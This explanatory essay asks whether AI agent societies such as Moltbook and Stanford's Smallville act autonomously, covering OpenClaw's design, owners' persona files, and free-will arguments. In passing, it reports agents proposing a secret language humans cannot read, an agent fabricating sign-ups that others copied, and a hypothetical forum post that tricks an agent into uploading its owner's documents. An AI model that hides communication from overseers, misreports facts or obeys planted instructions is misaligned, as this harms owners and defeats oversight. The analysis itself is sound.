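# When is a society of AI agents autonomous, and when is it a prompted performance?

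## How AI agent populations are built and where people shape them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that gives it memory, tools and repeated chances to act. An agent population is a group of agents that can affect one another. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built such populations in simulated towns, in long-running worlds such as Emergence World, and on public forums. The best-known forum is Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026 for agents to post on while people watch. Some observers describe these populations as societies that run themselves, while others think the agents are acting out what people wrote for them.

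The disagreement is about autonomy, which is separate from both consciousness and capability. A chess program can beat every human player without having any say in whether it plays. A fair amount of the argument depends on who writes which piece of text and when a person can step in, so we begin with how these populations are built.

### How one agent runs

OpenClaw is a convenient program to examine because agents on Moltbook run on it and its documentation is public. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. It is free and runs on the owner's computer, and the owner talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app.

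Each agent is built around a language model that its owner picks. The model takes in text and produces more text. It keeps nothing between calls, so everything that looks like a lasting character comes from text the program gives it each time.

That text begins with a standing section called the system prompt. OpenClaw assembles it from a few plain text files in a folder: operating instructions, a persona file describing the agent's character, notes on tools, the agent's name, and a profile of the owner. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University, which runs several of these agents, notes in its guide *OpenClaw AI Agents* that the persona is already in the prompt when the model starts, so the agent does not choose to consult it.

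The program places any new input, such as a message from the owner, after the system prompt. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page, sending an email, or running a command on the computer. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool request.

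Memory also depends on files. OpenClaw's default operating instructions, *AGENTS.md*, include the line "You wake up fresh each session" and describe the files as the agent's continuity. The agent writes daily notes into dated files. Every few days it rereads them and copies what seems worth keeping into a long-term memory file, which the program loads into later private sessions with the owner.

When nobody is writing to the agent, a timer called the heartbeat sets all this off. In the version that OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation described in spring 2026, the timer fired every 30 minutes by default and sent the model a fixed message, which asked it to read a checklist file and "Follow it strictly." If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply with a code word, which the program discarded. The program didn't call the model if the checklist was empty, but if the file was missing,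 the run went ahead and the model decided what to do. This was probably the least directed moment in the design. In the newer version, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, heartbeats are ordinary scheduled jobs. There is still a default check every half hour, which the owner can edit, disable or delete.

An agent's visit to a forum typically begins when the timer fires. The program assembles the persona, instructions and memory, and the model reads them along with the checklist, which includes looking at the forum. The model requests the latest posts, reads them, and writes a comment, which the program submits. The model then adds a line to its notes, and the agent stops until the timer fires again. The agents form a population because one agent's comment becomes part of the text that another agent's model reads when its own timer fires.

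### Where people come in

People can shape what such an agent does at six points, listed here from the farthest from any particular act to the nearest: the model's training, the persona file, the platform's instructions, the choice of environment and tools, live prompting, and a person posting under the agent's name.

Before anyone sets up an agent, the company that makes the model trains it on a vast body of human writing. The company then usually adds instruction tuning, a further round of training that teaches the model to do what people ask. The agent's owner doesn't control this training. Every agent that runs on the same model shares it, so when many agents behave alike, their shared training may be the reason.

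Owners shape their agents mainly through the persona file, although many may never change the default. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the sentences "You're becoming someone" and "Have opinions." OpenClaw's developers advise in a guide for owners: "If you want better personality, write stronger instructions." In *When Agents Talk*, a study of harmful content on Moltbook, 10a Labs (2026) concludes that owners determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, so agents work more like "directed personas" than independent actors.

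That conclusion needs some qualification, because agents can rewrite these files. The default persona file ends with a line telling the agent that the file is "yours to evolve" and a request to let the owner know of any change. Flux, one of the agents around the Bau Lab, began in a conversation with another agent rather than through a human's setup. But agents don't always initiate their own edits. OpenClaw's documentation includes a message for owners to paste in, with instructions for the agent to rewrite its own persona. The first change listed is that the agent now has strong opinions. The agent writes the resulting file, but at least the decision that it should have strong opinions came from the message.

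Platform instructions come from whoever runs the place where the agents meet. Moltbook's instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in the site's first days, had each agent add an entry to its heartbeat checklist. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow it. Moltbook's operators could therefore change what many agents did by editing one file. Another copy, which the add-on library ClawHub lists under *Molt Skills*, shortens the four hours to 30 minutes. Moltbook's operators also offered ideas for posts. Goldberg's *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook*, a security company's blog post, quotes a list that includes asking for advice on a tricky problem and starting a discussion about life as an agent.

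The environment and tools shape agents less directly. A ranking system can influence what an agent replies to by selecting which posts it sees, and 10a Labs counts feeds and rankings among the main influences on behaviour on Moltbook. Tools limit what an agent can do. An OpenClaw agent can read and write local files, install add-ons from outside sources and run commands, so a bad instruction it picks up on a forum can have effects well beyond the forum. The owner can also restrict what the agent does with its tools. Under the OpenClaw defaults, an agent may search the web and organise files freely, but it must ask before sending an email or posting in public. An agent that comments on a forum several times a day has therefore either received some standing permission or strayed from its default instructions.

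Live prompting means that a person tells the agent what to do or say at that moment. An owner can send an ordinary chat message or use a command that wakes the agent at once with an instruction attached. The resulting post may look the same as one that followed a routine heartbeat.

The most direct way for a person to shape a post is to write it and submit it through the agent's account. Moltbook has a test meant to admit only agents, but 10a Labs reports that people can solve it by hand or with a language model's help, then post through the site's programming interface. It also found two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 in one minute. Posts submitted this way can come from a person or from a script that uses no model, without any agent involved.

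### Four things "autonomous" can mean

Computer scientists were arguing over the meaning of "autonomous" long before language models. In 1995, Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab proposed that autonomous agents are computer systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and thereby achieve the aims "for which they are designed". This definition uses "autonomously" to explain "autonomous", and it leaves the goals to the designer.

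Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, quote Maes's definition among a dozen or so others and then offer their own, hoping to separate agents from ordinary software. Their autonomous agent meets five conditions:

1. It is situated in an environment and is part of it.
2. It senses that environment and acts on it.
3. It does so over time.
4. It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".
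5. Its actions affect what it senses later.

"Is it an Agent, or Just a Program?" counts even a thermostat as an agent, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again.

Franklin and Graesser briefly raise the question of whether a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month is an agent, but they don't answer it. A similar case is a script that runs every half hour and deletes old files when the disk is nearly full. It senses the disk, acts on it, and senses the changed disk on its next run. The script is dormant between runs, but so is an agent on a heartbeat, whose model does nothing between ticks. Anyone who counts the timer as part of the system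 for one has to count it for the other. Franklin and Graesser also class a program called Sumpy as an agent. It moves through a file system compressing and backing up files, and goes to sleep when the computer is busy.

So many systems meet the definition because it requires little on the points now in dispute. A software agent's "own agenda" may be goals that someone else designed into it. Unscripted action is a separate, optional property, which Franklin and Graesser call "flexible". On shutting an agent down, they write that "some human can pull the plug, but not always". People who disagree about whether an agent population is autonomous often have one of these further properties in mind without naming it. It helps to distinguish four senses of autonomy.

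Operational autonomy means acting for a stretch of time without step-by-step human direction. The thermostat has it, and so do the disk script and an OpenClaw agent left running without new instructions. This is the weakest sense of autonomy, and product descriptions that call an agent autonomous are usually accurate in this sense.

An agent or group is self-governing when it acts on its own goals and rules. The difficulty is defining "own", so anyone who uses the idea should explain what would make a goal belong to an agent. A thermostat presumably isn't self-governing under any definition, since someone else picks the temperature.

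Self-maintenance means that a system repairs itself and secures what it needs to run. OpenClaw agents show small signs of this. The Bau Lab describes agents that reinstalled missing browser software after a restart and wrote a script to prevent a repeat. It also describes agents restoring a crashed email connection at three in the morning without being asked. These are anecdotes from a web page that the agents themselves apparently helped to build. People still supplied the machines and the models.

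Freedom from override means that nobody can stop, edit, reset or redirect the agent or its environment. It differs in kind from the other three because it concerns a power that people hold, whether or not they use it. If an owner leaves an agent alone for a month, the agent has operational autonomy during that time but still has no freedom from override.

An agent can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in another. Franklin and Graesser count computer viruses as software agents, and a virus loose on the internet may be impossible for anyone to recall even though its author fixed all its goals. Such a virus is free from override but has no real self-governance. Moltbook's agents are closer to the reverse, because their owners can switch them off but give them written instructions that leave a lot of room. 10a Labs calls their condition "delegated agency": people write the instructions,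 and automated systems carry them out among other agents, sometimes with results that no single person controls. By this description, the agents have operational autonomy, but the term leaves open whether they govern themselves, or perhaps slightly suggests that they don't.

### The Valentine's party of 2023

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, shows how the channels combine in practice. The team, mostly at Stanford, built a simulated town called Smallville, where 25 agents lived in a setting like the computer game The Sims. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, which is primitive by the standards of 2026. Simulating two days of town life took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

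Each agent started from one paragraph of description. At every time step the program gave the agent a list of what was nearby, stored those observations in its memory, and asked the model whether to carry on with the current plan or react. Memories soon outgrew what the model could read at once, so the program scored them and passed along only the highest:

score = recency + importance + relevance

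The program scaled each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so a memory not retrieved for a day kept about 89 percent of its recency before scaling. The model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10 (tidying a room got 2, asking a crush on a date got 8). Relevance measured how close in meaning the memory was to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent memories. Each morning it sketched a plan in five to eight chunks, then broke these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. To turn up at a party, an agent therefore had to hear about it, retrieve that memory at the right time, and include the party in its plan for the day.

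The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café from five to seven on February 14. They wrote no invitations and no guest list. By the end of the second day, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party. The researchers traced how each of the other 12 found out to a particular conversation in its memory, and five of those 12 came to the café. The researchers planted another agent's run for mayor in the same way, and the number of agents who knew about it rose from one to eight. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs.

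The persona paragraphs that people wrote shaped the simulation more than the usual telling suggests. In their summary, Park and colleagues mention a single notion that the user specified, but in their fuller account they list two, because they had also written into the description of Isabella's friend Maria that she had a crush on Klaus. Maria then asked Klaus to the party, which traces directly back to that line in her description.

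The rest of the party's details came from training, since the model had already learned from human writing that a Valentine's party involves decorations and dates. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning also made the agents too agreeable. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions, even when they didn't suit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she later said she was interested in English literature.

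Smallville had no platform rules like Moltbook's. The closest equivalent was a set of fixed questions in the program, which repeatedly prompted the agents for what they planned and whether they should react. The researchers designed the whole environment, including the individual rooms. Agents sometimes misunderstood it, and some entered the one-person dormitory bathroom while it was occupied, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people.

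A user could address an agent as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to obey, or set a stove on fire by typing that it was burning. A user could also take over an existing inhabitant, and the other agents would treat that character no differently. Nobody did any of this during the two days that the researchers measured.

Nobody scripted who would tell whom about the party or who would come. The absent guests are better evidence of this than the ones who came, since anyone scripting a party would have had the guests arrive. Three of the seven absentees cited conflicts; Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four had expressed interest in coming but made no plan to. Still, an unscripted absence is not necessarily a choice. Another resident, Tom, recalled in an interview that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was unsure whether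 there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory without the other. Similar retrieval failures may explain some of the absences.

The experiment also cannot show how much the agents' interaction contributed, because the team ran the town only once. They never tried it without Maria's crush or with a different model, and they tested versions of the agents without memory, planning or reflection only by interviewing individual agents. Park and colleagues write that the agents "autonomously" spread the invitations, and they add in a footnote that the behaviour does not imply "genuine agency", likening the agents to animated Disney characters. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to operational autonomy and the second to something more.

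People intervened more in a later, real-world party planned in AI Village, a project in which several language models share a chat and work on tasks with real consequences. The agents got stuck on choosing a venue. AI Digest, which runs the project, records that on day 70 a man named Adam told them to stop looking at venues, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. They chose Dolores Park. Three days later he had to tell them that some lost sign-ups they all remembered had never existed. He thought one agent had made them up and the others had copied the error into their memories. In Smallville, by contrast, a person supplied the wish for a party and did not intervene after that.

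People disagree about whether that difference matters. When a person writes the post, no agent has done anything, so that case needs no theory. Every language model has been trained, so if training alone made behavior a performance, no population of such agents could be autonomous. The remaining influences are the persona file, the platform's instructions, the environment, the live prompt, and an override that people may hold but never use. The open questions are which of these, if any, turns what the agents do together into a performance of what people wrote, and whether it does so just by being present or only when it determines the particular act.

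## The view that prompted agents are puppets

The strictest view is that any human-written instruction makes an agent a puppet, whatever it posts and however long its owner leaves it alone. This view became popular within days of Moltbook's launch, and it had some factual support, since several of the forum's most famous posts turned out to be hoaxes or advertising.

### What happened on Moltbook

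Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. He says he described what he wanted and AI wrote all the code. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted a place where agents could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind." Five days later the site claimed 1.5 million agents, which had posted more than 124,000 times in nearly 15,000 forums.

A few posts made Moltbook famous. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes an agent that created a religion called Crustafarianism and built a website for it. The religion had five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt. Another agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others proposed a language that only agents would use. Agents also wrote a lot about consciousness. One post, quoted in Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*,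 argued that humans can't prove to each other that they are conscious, but "at least they have the subjective certainty of experience." Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but later called it a dumpster fire.

Much of the excitement rested on bad evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes him as finding that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that doesn't exist. One of the two was the proposal for a new language, which came from a bot whose owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs, according to Reason (2026). Platformer lists other fakes,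 including a post in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. The screenshots that had impressed Karpathy were also fake.

The site was also badly insecure. On January 31, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a key in the site's public code gave anyone full access to its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database exposed 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. With these tokens, a stranger could post as any agent. Strangers could also rewrite existing posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing one. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz first made contact. By then the best-known screenshots were already circulating, and nobody can be sure that every post from those days is what an agent submitted.

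Even with a secure database, a person could have posted as an agent with an ordinary web request, because the site had no way to check whether the sender was a model. A reporter from *Wired* did this fairly easily with ChatGPT's help. In early February, Moltbook added its test to keep humans out, a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person. The two spam campaigns in *When Agents Talk* both date from January 31, before the test existed, so they show how open the site was at first but can't be used to judge how well the test works.

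The database also showed that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, or one owner for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots." But the ratio is less reliable than it looks. Huamani reports that Gal Nagli, who heads threat exposure at Wiz, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those, the rest come to about 29 per owner. Most registered accounts also seem not to have posted, since the posts that 10a Labs collected up to February 13 came from about 39,500 accounts. The ratio is also weak evidence of who wrote the posts, because a person with 88 agents is, if anything, less likely to be typing for each of them than a person with one.

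Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

The forum is still running but has changed considerably. The Brazilian magazine Exame analysed 24,538 posts from January to October for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). In the viral phase, the ten busiest accounts wrote 6 percent of the sampled posts. From June to September, ten accounts wrote 52 percent. Three of these accounts posted about every three minutes, although the site's public limit is one post every 30 minutes. By a keyword count, posts mentioning Crustafarianism fell from 16.7 to 0.7 percent, and posts about consciousness fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percent. Posts about agent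 engineering rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent. One of September's most popular topics was tool requests that stay in a queue after losing their authorization.

### Two claims in one criticism

The best-known label for the sceptical view comes from Will Douglas Heaven's article "Moltbook was peak AI theater", published in *MIT Technology Review* on February 6. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes its central passage in *On Moltbook*. Heaven writes that people posing as bots posted many of the viral comments, and that even the bot-written posts result from people "pulling the strings, more puppetry than autonomy." Heaven also quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agent systems for businesses. Greyling says that humans are involved at every step, from setup to publishing, and that "nothing happens without explicit human direction."

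Other critics reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, calls agents directed, or "programmable", personas because of the files that owners write. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told the Associated Press that models have learned from both Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés.

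The puppet claim is that even a post written by an agent belongs to whoever configured the agent. It differs from the impersonation claim, which is that people wrote the posts. Investigators can check the impersonation claim post by post, as Stewart did, but they can't confirm the puppet claim that way, because it is about posts that agents did write.

The impersonation claim is well supported for some of the famous posts and much less so for the rest. Stewart expected a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that humans had chosen. Platformer gives several reasons to think that bots wrote much of the forum, including the volume of posts and the blogger Scott Alexander's finding that posts by his own agent read much like the others. Anthropic's Claude, the model behind many of the agents, also has a documented tendency to drift towards consciousness when it talks with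 copies of itself, so posts on that subject did not need a human author. Exame found 651 comments on popular posts that apparently contained leaked instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wants a short, genuine comment, which people typing by hand have no reason to write. Ning Li of Tsinghua University has tried to estimate the extent of human influence from the timing of posts.

The leaked lines show a model writing what it was told to write, but they don't show who gave the instruction, so they aren't clear evidence for the puppet claim. The "user" in such a line could be an owner at a keyboard or the fixed message that the heartbeat sends.

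Greyling's statement is ambiguous in a similar way. If "explicit human direction" means that a person set up each agent, the statement is mostly true. If it means that a person directs each post, the statement is false for any agent that posts on a heartbeat, without a person telling it to. Heaven adds that the agents do nothing they haven't been prompted to do. This is true of every language model, but on Moltbook much of the prompt comes from other agents. When an agent answers a stranger's comment, the relevant part of its prompt may not have come from its owner or any other human.

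So the puppet claim needs a better argument than the fact that agents have prompts. Philosophers have developed one in their work on human free will.

### Plum, Ernie and the persona file

The argument began as an attack on compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and be responsible for their acts even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists usually say that an act is free when it results in the right way from the person's own desires and reasoning. Their opponents imagine a person who meets this condition only because someone else arranged it.

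In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagines a Professor Plum who kills a Ms. White for personal gain. Plum reasons about it, acts in character, and would have acted differently if he had seen strong enough reasons to. Pereboom then varies how Plum came to be like this:

1. Neuroscientists use a radio-like device to make Plum reason selfishly just as he begins to think about what to do.
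2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and years later this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where physical causes determine everything.

Most people excuse Plum when the neuroscientists are working the device. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so we should excuse Plum in the last case too. If determinism is true, the last case describes all of us.

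Alfred Mele's version, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), has only one step. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the universe's laws and present state to assemble a human zygote, atom by atom, that will grow into a man named Ernie, who will deliberate carefully, decide to act, and bring the event about. After that she leaves him alone. If Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, it is hard to say why a person from an ordinary zygote in the same universe would be. Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, but he thinks compatibilists need to answer the argument.

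These stories line up fairly well with the ways in which people shape agents. The radio device is like live prompting. A persona file is closer to Diana's zygote: someone writes it before the agent acts and can then walk away. Adapted to persona files, the argument runs as follows:

1. If someone installs an agent's values in order to get a certain act, and those values produce the act, then the act is not the agent's own.
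2. Owners who write persona files install their agents' values.
3. They do this in order to get certain posts, and the files produce those posts.
4. Therefore the posts are not the agents' own.

Suppose the maker of a messaging app writes a persona file describing an agent that longs for privacy and urges other agents to find a channel humans can't read. On its next scheduled run, the agent finds a thread about screenshots and writes a moving plea for a secret language. The app's maker typed none of the plea and may never read it. Still, most of us would call it marketing, and it would be odd to credit the agent with a wish for privacy. The argument explains why, even though no human posed as the agent.

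The puppet view goes further than Pereboom and Mele do. They ask whether Plum and Ernie are morally responsible, and someone could agree that Plum deserves no blame but still insist that Plum decided to kill White. Also, even if the posts aren't the agents' own, it doesn't follow that they belong to the owners. To show that, a critic has to add a claim about what the owners wanted. The app's maker clearly wanted pleas of that kind, but many owners have nothing so definite in mind.

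### Upbringing, latitude and employees

People don't choose their upbringing either. Parents teach their children honesty so that they will behave honestly, and when a grown daughter returns a lost wallet, we still think of the act as hers. If the first premise is true as it stands, it wasn't. Pereboom could accept much of this, since he doubts that anyone deserves praise or blame in the deepest sense. But a critic can't use the premise to show that Moltbook differs from a forum full of people, because it makes the people puppets too.

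Michael McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who isn't clearly free of responsibility, and argues that the Plum with the radio device isn't clearly free of it either. If this works, an act doesn't stop being the agent's own just because someone else installed the agent's values.

The critic can reply that a persona file is very different from an upbringing. Children meet many influences, argue with their parents, and drop some of what they learned. A persona file usually has one author and takes effect immediately. The difference is real but one of degree, and OpenClaw's agents can rewrite their files.

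Pereboom's own explanation of why we excuse Plum raises a harder problem for the critic. He points out that if we replaced the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance, Plum would seem no more responsible. If so, the manipulators' intentions don't matter, and we excuse Plum because causes beyond his control determined what he did. For a Moltbook agent, those causes include the model's training and other agents' comments as well as the persona file, so the owner has no special claim to the post. To argue that the owner does have one, the critic has to disagree with Pereboom and say that intentions matter, which makes it important to know what each owner intended.

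Owners usually don't write the file to get a particular post, and they can't do what Diana did, which was to pick one event and calculate exactly how to get it. Programs normally pick the model's words partly at random, so the same file and the same thread can lead to different posts on different runs. The owner also can't know what the other agents will have written by then. Randomness doesn't make a post the agent's own, any more than it makes a die choose its number, but it does mean that the file didn't settle what the post would be. 10a Labs allows in *When Agents Talk* that some owners may leave their agents "significant latitude", which fits poorly with its broader conclusion. For example, an agent that runs on the default persona file, which advises it to have opinions, might comment on a thread about expired permissions, a topic its owner may not know exists. The third premise is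 false in this case, because nobody wrote the file to get that comment.

An owner can still aim for a kind of post without caring about the exact words. The app's maker would have been happy with many different pleas for privacy, so the plea that appeared is the maker's doing even though the model picked the wording. A reasonable test is to remove the relevant line from the file and see whether the behaviour goes away. In Smallville, Maria probably wouldn't have invited Klaus without the line about her crush, whereas no line told any guest to stay home. Whether Crustafarianism was the owner's doing depends on what the owner had asked for, which Platformer doesn't report. It would be more clearly the owner's doing if the agent had been told to found a religion than if it had been told to be creative.

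Ordinary delegation also counts against the puppet claim. A manager tells a saleswoman to sell more in Ohio, and she decides whom to call and what to say. Nobody thinks of her as a puppet. An agent that is given an aim and left to run for a week makes similar decisions about means, and it seems arbitrary to count hers and ignore the agent's. The comparison is much weaker for the goal itself. She had her own reasons for taking the job, such as the salary, and she can dispute the target or quit. The agent pursues its owner's aim because the aim is in its prompt and training has made the model follow prompts. So the comparison supports operational autonomy, with a fair amount of discretion, but gives no reason to think the agent governs itself.

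The impersonation claim holds only for particular posts. People staged or invented several of the posts that made Moltbook famous, but nobody has shown that they wrote most of the forum. The puppet claim fails as a general rule about agents with prompts, but a narrower version is defensible: a post belongs to the owner to the extent that the owner configured the agent to produce posts of that kind. This version covers the app marketers and spammers, but not the many dull comments by agents on default settings. Those comments may not come from the agents' own goals either.

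### Who answers for what an agent does

If agents are puppets, the people who run them are responsible for what they do. Moltbook's rules have moved in this direction. According to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, the site had five simple rules before the sale, under which agents were responsible for their posts and owners were expected to monitor them. Within days of the sale, new terms denied agents any "legal eligibility" and made users "solely responsible" for their agents' "actions or omissions". The law firm AMLEGALS thinks owners are already responsible under existing law. The firm treats the owner as the principal, the legal term for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, who has to answer for it if the agent leaks a trade secret or smears a competitor.

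People can accept all this without believing that agents are puppets. AMLEGALS also considers a malicious post that tricks an agent into uploading its owner's documents. The owner neither wrote the instruction nor wanted the result, but the firm still regards it as the owner's data breach, probably one that shows inadequate security. The owner put the agent to work, benefits from it and can switch it off, which is reason enough to hold the owner responsible however much the agent decides for itself. Employers are often liable for their employees' carelessness on similar grounds, and nobody infers that the employees made no decisions.

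The word "solely" is harder to defend. Moltbook's operators write the instructions that agents fetch from the site, and in January they left a database open, so a stranger could alter what thousands of agents read. Anyone who plants a malicious instruction also bears some of the blame. Terms of service can divide liability between Meta and its users, but they can't absolve the other contributors of blame.

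Holding owners responsible also requires finding them. In an internal post quoted by TechRound, the Meta executive Vishal Shah described Moltbook as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners." According to the site's figures, reported in Exame, 214,000 of its 2.92 million registered agents, or 7.3 percent, had a verified link to a person on October 1, 2026. Many of the others may never have posted. If one of them causes harm, the terms make its owner responsible, but the site may be unable to identify that person.

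## The view that role-play with real causes and effects is real action

Scott Alexander argued on February 2 in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026) that a Moltbook agent can be playing a part and still really be doing something. He proposed judging agents by causes and effects that people can check, and set aside whether they are conscious or care about what they write, since we may never find out.

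### Alexander's two tests

The causes test checks whether a post reflects something true of the agent's situation. Suppose an agent complains that it hates its life because its owner is making it work on a cryptocurrency site. We would check whether the site exists, whether the agent is working on it, and whether the agent is more likely to complain when the job is going badly, for example because the code has many bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. If the complaint would have appeared however the job was going, we can't learn anything about the job from it.

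Alexander thinks we can also partly check an agent's claim to hate crypto work. Suppose its owner next wants it to earn some money and lets it choose between more crypto work and drop shipping, which means selling goods that a supplier sends straight to the buyer. We could see whether an agent that has complained about crypto work is more likely to choose drop shipping. If frustrating work puts the agent into some internal state, and that state steers it away from similar work, Alexander is happy to say that the work annoys it. He leaves the question of whether it feels irritated to philosophers.

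The effects test is whether a post changes what agents later do, especially away from the forum. Alexander imagines an agent religion that forbids tool use on the Sabbath. If its members keep using tools all week, the rule is only fiction. But it would have a real effect if a programmer who sent an agent to Moltbook as a joke found that the agent stopped work on an unrelated project one day in seven. Alexander also imagines agents that lament their memory loss and then build memory software that people use, and agents that organise against the forum's spammers.

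Alexander's best-known example is a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man keeps asking himself what a real barbarian would do, and he does it so well that he raises a horde, robs the bank, defeats the police and overthrows the mayor. Alexander doubts that there is still a fact about whether the man is only playing.

The comparison is imperfect because we know what it would mean for the man to be pretending. He had a life before the fair, and he may want something different from what his character wants. It is much less clear that a language model has anything comparable apart from the role it plays.

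### Role-play without an actor

Alexander draws on the pseudonymous writer janus's 2022 theory that a language model is a simulator. Training gives the model a rule for continuing text, somewhat as physics gives a rule for how one state of the world follows another. The same physical laws govern a rock and a fox, but the laws don't have the fox's goals. Similarly, one model can continue text by a pirate or a helpful assistant. These characters, which janus calls simulacra, can have goals even if the rule that produces them has none.

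Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from what the model computes. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text opens by describing a friendly assistant, the likely continuations will suit a friendly assistant. The training text also includes novels and films, so the model can continue in the manner of a rejected lover or a rogue AI. An agent on a forum for AIs can therefore draw on many stories about machines becoming conscious.

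A language model's role-play is closer to improvised theatre than to acting from a script, and Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why. A player asks the model to think of an object, then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model picks nothing and gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. The character it plays also stays open, within the limits of what the text has settled so far.

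Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no authentic voice behind the characters and that it is "role-play all the way down". This removes one of the sceptics' arguments, even though it sounds like support for them. When we say that someone is merely playing a part, we usually mean that the player wants something else. If there is no player, the part can't be hiding what the player wants. Shanahan and colleagues add that once role-play has real effects, for example through email, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot". In Alexander's example, a model that plays a helpful assistant well enough gives you the pasta recipe you wanted. Similarly, a program that an agent "pretends" to write is still a program if it runs.

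Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Companies have since trained the models behind most agents to behave like one particular assistant, so these models probably play a narrower range of characters. Shanahan and colleagues also concede in a footnote that a model could play twenty questions properly by writing its object down where the player can't see it. Similarly, an OpenClaw agent starts every run from the same written character, stored in its persona and memory files. The agent as a whole can therefore keep to a choice or character that the model alone would lose.

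### Beliefs and desires as explanations

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict richly and reliably by treating it as a rational agent really has beliefs and desires. He calls this method the intentional stance. We work out what the thing should do given what it believes and wants, rather than predicting its behaviour from physics or from what its designer built it to do. Against a chess computer, the intentional stance is the only practical method. Nobody can calculate the computer's next move from its circuits, but anyone who plays chess can guess that it will protect its queen.

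However, attributing beliefs and desires is useful only when it helps us predict something we couldn't predict more simply. Dennett jokes that we could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. Similarly, Alexander mentions a Moltbook agent called Captain Clawd that talks like a pirate. The explanation that its prompt tells it to talk like a pirate probably predicts its posts as well as any account of what it wants. But if an agent began avoiding crypto jobs after a bad one, and nothing in its instructions mentioned crypto, dislike would be the shortest explanation that works.

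The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), says that for many questions it is enough that AIs act as if they had wants and goals. That doesn't seem to be enough for autonomy, because two agents can act on the same goal even if one arrived at it independently and the other got it from its owner.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that agents with memory and planning have beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories, not only on Dennett's. One of their examples is Smallville, where Isabella's stored intention to hold a party shaped her plans and led her to invite people. On one family of theories, a belief is a stored representation that changes with what the agent observes, and a desire is one that leads to action together with beliefs, as Isabella's intention did. On other theories, beliefs and desires depend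 on what the agent would say and do in a range of situations, and Isabella meets those criteria fairly well too.

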